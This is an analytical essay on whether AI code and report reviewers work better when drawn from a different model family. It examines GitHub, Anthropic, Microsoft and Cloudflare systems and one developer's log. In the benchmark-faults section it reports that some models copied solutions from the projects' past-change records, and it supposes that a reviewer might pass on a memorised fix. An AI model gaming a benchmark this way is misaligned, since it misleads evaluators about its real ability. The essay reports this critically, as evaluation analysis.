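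Rubber Duck can read the project but cannot edit files or run commands that change anything. The worker decides what to do with Rubber Duck's comments and can go ahead even when an issue is labelled "blocking", the category for the most serious issues. A worker that hasn't detected that it is in a loop won't consult Rubber Duck, but a loop detector in the harness could request the review instead.

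GitHub tested the pair on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of large coding problems from real software projects. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the GPT-5.4 reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 alone. If $S$, $O$ and $P$ are the scores of Sonnet, Opus and the pair, then

$$\frac{P - S}{O - S} = 0.747$$

The announcement does not give the three scores, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The reviewer added 3 points if Opus was 4 points ahead of Sonnet, and 9 points if Opus was 12 points ahead.

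Judging by other figures, the gain was probably at the lower end. On problems that involve at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone. GitHub found that the reviewer helped more on difficult problems like these, so the gain over the whole benchmark was probably below 3.8%. If the 3.8% means percentage points, Opus probably led Sonnet by less than about five points.

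The pair also scored 4.8% higher on the hardest problems, which GitHub identified over three trials. If GitHub chose the problems Sonnet had failed most often, part of this gain could be luck, because Sonnet alone would probably do somewhat better on them in any new attempt.

The announcement includes no score for a second Claude model as the reviewer or for GPT-5.4 working alone. Without these two controls, the gain can't be attributed to using a reviewer from a different model family.

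GitHub's examples are real and serious bugs, but a fresh reviewer from any model family might have found them. In one, a loop overwrote the same entry on each pass, so three of four search categories disappeared without an error message. In another, three files still read a stored value that the new code had stopped writing.

Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) reports a less favourable result on Python tasks from the same benchmark. One agent wrote the code, a second commented on it and a third addressed the comments. The reviewers raised legitimate issues, but the mean score did not change significantly.

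### Faults in the benchmark

SWE-Bench Pro also has many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some tasks are too strict, vague or misleading, and OpenAI has withdrawn its endorsement of the benchmark. A separate audit of the whole set, in the LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15% to 24% of cases are unsolvable. Some tests accept a solution only if it uses the same class names as the original programmers.

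Tasks that no system can solve do not affect GitHub's ratio, because they lower all three scores by the same amount. Tasks that reward copying or memory are a greater concern. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. If a reviewer remembered the original fix and passed it to the worker, the pair's score would rise even if the reviewer had not analysed the worker's code. There is no evidence that this happened with Rubber Duck, but the benchmark's flaws make a gain of a few points harder to interpret.

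### A stronger adviser from the same family

Anthropic's advisor tool lets Sonnet or Haiku consult Opus, a stronger model. Opus can return a signal to stop, but Anthropic describes the adviser as giving guidance only. Opus cannot use tools in this role, so it can't run a test to settle a doubt. Developers can cap the number of consultations per request.

The clearest gain is on BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus as its adviser. The gap is far too large to be chance, and Anthropic lists the same settings for both runs. The pair cost more than Haiku alone. It scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone but cost 85% less per task.

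On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 coding problems in nine programming languages, Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 percentage points higher with Opus as its adviser, and each task cost 11.9% less. However, the settings also differed, according to a footnote. Sonnet alone could reason at length before acting, while Sonnet with the adviser ran without this feature and received extra coding instructions written by Anthropic. Turning off the reasoning probably saved tokens, so the lower cost may have little to do with the advice. The higher score could also come partly from the instructions.

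Haiku's larger gain fits the evidence that weak workers benefit most from a much stronger reviewer, although the two figures come from different kinds of task. Anthropic compared only Claude models, so neither result shows whether a stronger adviser from the same family is better or worse than one from another developer. Anthropic recommends that developers test Sonnet alone, Sonnet with Opus as adviser, and Opus alone on their own tasks, which would show whether the pair is worth its cost.

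### Reports drafted by GPT and reviewed by Claude

In March 2026, Microsoft announced a review step called Critique for Researcher, its agent that writes reports using the web and a user's work documents. Critique assigns generation and evaluation to different models (gauravanand, 2026, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*). According to Microsoft's help page, GPT writes the report, and Claude then makes a second pass to improve its structure and completeness. The trade publication Cloud Wars reports that the reviewer requires a reliable source and a precise citation for every key claim.

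Critique improves the draft before the user receives it, so it has more influence on the result than Rubber Duck, whose comments the worker may ignore. Critique also does two jobs, so a report can score higher either because the reviewer removed a false claim or because it added a missing topic and tidied the text.

Microsoft evaluated Critique on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks in ten fields. *Microsoft Copilot Researcher Gets a Two-Brain Upgrade* (Office Watch) reports that Critique scored 13.88% higher than Perplexity Deep Research, the best system in the benchmark's original paper. *Microsoft adds multi-model AI to Copilot Researcher, raising accuracy stakes* (longform.social, 2026) gives the lead as 7.0 points, which implies scores of roughly 57 and 50. The two products differ in many ways, so this lead does not measure the reviewer's effect.

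Microsoft's comparison with Researcher running on a single model is more useful. Cloud Wars reports that Critique improved breadth and depth of analysis by 32% and presentation by 46%. A second pass can improve both without correcting any errors. Office Watch also lists a gain of 2.58 points in factual accuracy, compared with 3.33 for breadth and depth and 3.04 for presentation. It describes all the improvements as statistically significant. Critique therefore seems to improve accuracy too, though by less than the other qualities.

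Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* quotes Microsoft's claim that the design "exceeds traditional single model approaches". The comparison with a single model supports the claim that a report with a second pass is better than one without, but not that the second pass has to come from a different model. Testing that would require a control in which the same model writes and reviews the report.

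Microsoft introduced a second feature, Council, in which several models each write a report on the same question. The user sees the reports side by side, along with where they agree and differ. No agent has authority over another, and the user settles any disagreement. This avoids the risk of a reviewer being swayed by a confident draft, but it takes more of the user's time.

### Code review in which every reviewer is Claude

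The team that develops Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, relies on Claude to review code that Claude wrote. Osmani, Lunt and Wang write in *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026) that Claude produces about 90% of the product's code. The software developer paddo points out in *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026) that their account never mentions using another company's model as a reviewer.

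A change goes through several checks:

1. Claude runs the tests and builds the program, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh conversation.
2. The author opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the shared code. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding.
3. A separate automated review looks for security problems.
4. A classifier rates the risk of the change and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it.
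5. After the merge, Anthropic's staff usually use the new version first, and the team can quickly undo a change that causes trouble.

@IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of the post, adds that the software publishes a finding only if enough of the voting agents agree with it. The vote can filter out false alarms, but it can't recover a bug that all the searching agents missed, which may happen when they run on the same model.

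In this system, an open finding from a reviewer blocks the merge. According to @IT, the author can clear the finding by fixing the problem or by closing the discussion with a reason. Reviewers can therefore delay a change but cannot force the author to agree.

The version that Anthropic sells to customers has less authority. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a similar group of agents whose findings neither approve nor block a change. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the company's own system, which has more authority. A coordinator agent collects findings from up to seven specialised reviewers, removes duplicates and judges how serious each problem is. The system approves clean code and blocks merges when it finds serious problems.

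From June to September 2026, the number of changes that the Claude Code team merged more than doubled, while the share that it had to undo fell by more than 40%. These figures make it unlikely that same-model review was failing badly. However, if the number of merged changes had exactly doubled and the share undone had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of undone changes would still have risen by a fifth. The team was also using tests, human approval and gradual releases, so the drop in the share undone cannot be attributed to Claude's reviews alone. The figures also leave out mistakes that nobody has noticed.

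ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* reports earlier figures that Anthropic published when it launched the customer version. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments was 16% before automated review and 54% with it. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, which suggests few false alarms, provided that they marked the wrong findings when they saw them. The catch rate can't be calculated from these figures because nobody knows how many bugs the reviewers missed.

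### A review that would not end

One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair overnight. @IT reports that the team traced the code the reviewer kept flagging and found that about 59% of it had been there since the first review. The reviewer had missed those problems at first, then found a few more in each round.

Such loops are more likely when the author is an agent. It acts on even the smallest comment, and each new edit sets off another review. The team therefore changed its rules for repeated reviews. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. @IT gives the results for internal pull requests:

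| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passed after one round of review and repair | 65% | 78% |
| Needed five or more rounds | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Average number of reviews before passing | 2.08 | 1.32 |

The new rules clearly shortened the process, but these three measures can't show whether the reviewer still finds as many bugs.

The team can measure that with a collection of changes that caused incidents or that it had to undo. Engineers who knew the code confirmed each bug. The reviewer runs on this collection every day, and the team scores it again after changing the instructions, tools or model. The team could test another developer's reviewer on the same collection, but the comparison would favour that reviewer, because many of the recent bugs are there only because Claude's reviews missed them. A fair test would also need bugs that Claude had caught.

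InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) notes that the team still lacks one safeguard. @IT describes it as a circuit breaker that would automatically tighten the approval rules when incidents or reverted changes become more common. The engineers want it in place before they let more changes through without human approval.

### One developer's log of second-model reviews

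In paddo's view, Anthropic's process needs a reviewer model from another developer, because "if Claude has a blind spot, five Claudes share it". In paddo's projects, Claude reviews each change first, and then Codex, Grok or Gemini reviews it. Claude checks the second reviewer's findings against the code and discards those it judges false.

The log for 20 September to 27 October 2026 contains 597 reports from these second reviewers. paddo could match 51 of them to a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of the 51, the second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. One bug made the program count a refund twice if a payment service was slow to respond, and Codex and Grok found it independently. Another let one user read another's files. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

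The log can't show how often a second model would find a serious bug in a typical change, even though 29 of the 51 matched reviews found one. Those 51 reviews cover far fewer than 51 changes. The 44 serious bugs came from about ten changes, and one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews. That request went through many rounds, and paddo suspects that some of its later bugs came from earlier repairs. Changes with many bugs get more reviews, so they count several times in the total, while a clean change may count only once. The matched reviews are also only 9% of the log and not a random sample.

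There are other weaknesses, most of which paddo acknowledges. Claude's reviews ran at medium effort, so a more thorough review might have found some of the bugs it missed. Some edits were made between the two reviews, so Claude never had a chance to see every bug. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and paddo checked only some of them. Claude also decided which findings were real, so it may have rejected correct findings in the areas where it has a blind spot.

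Most importantly, paddo's log has no comparison with a second review by Claude. In Anthropic's overnight pull request, Claude's reviewer kept finding problems that it had missed in earlier rounds, so some of the bugs in the log might also have turned up if Claude had reviewed the changes again.

Better evidence for model-specific mistakes comes from paddo's replays of past changes to a real codebase, graded by the original tests. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another, GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in all four runs, at effort settings from medium to maximum, while Claude Sonnet included it in all 80 runs. Running the same model again would probably not have fixed either mistake. On another change, models from every developer failed.

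These are selected examples, and they test how models write code. A model that repeatedly makes a mistake when writing may still notice it when reviewing, especially if it can run the tests. paddo could test this by sending each change to a fresh Claude reviewer and a reviewer from another developer at the same time, with the same effort and instructions. A person could then judge the findings without knowing which model produced them.
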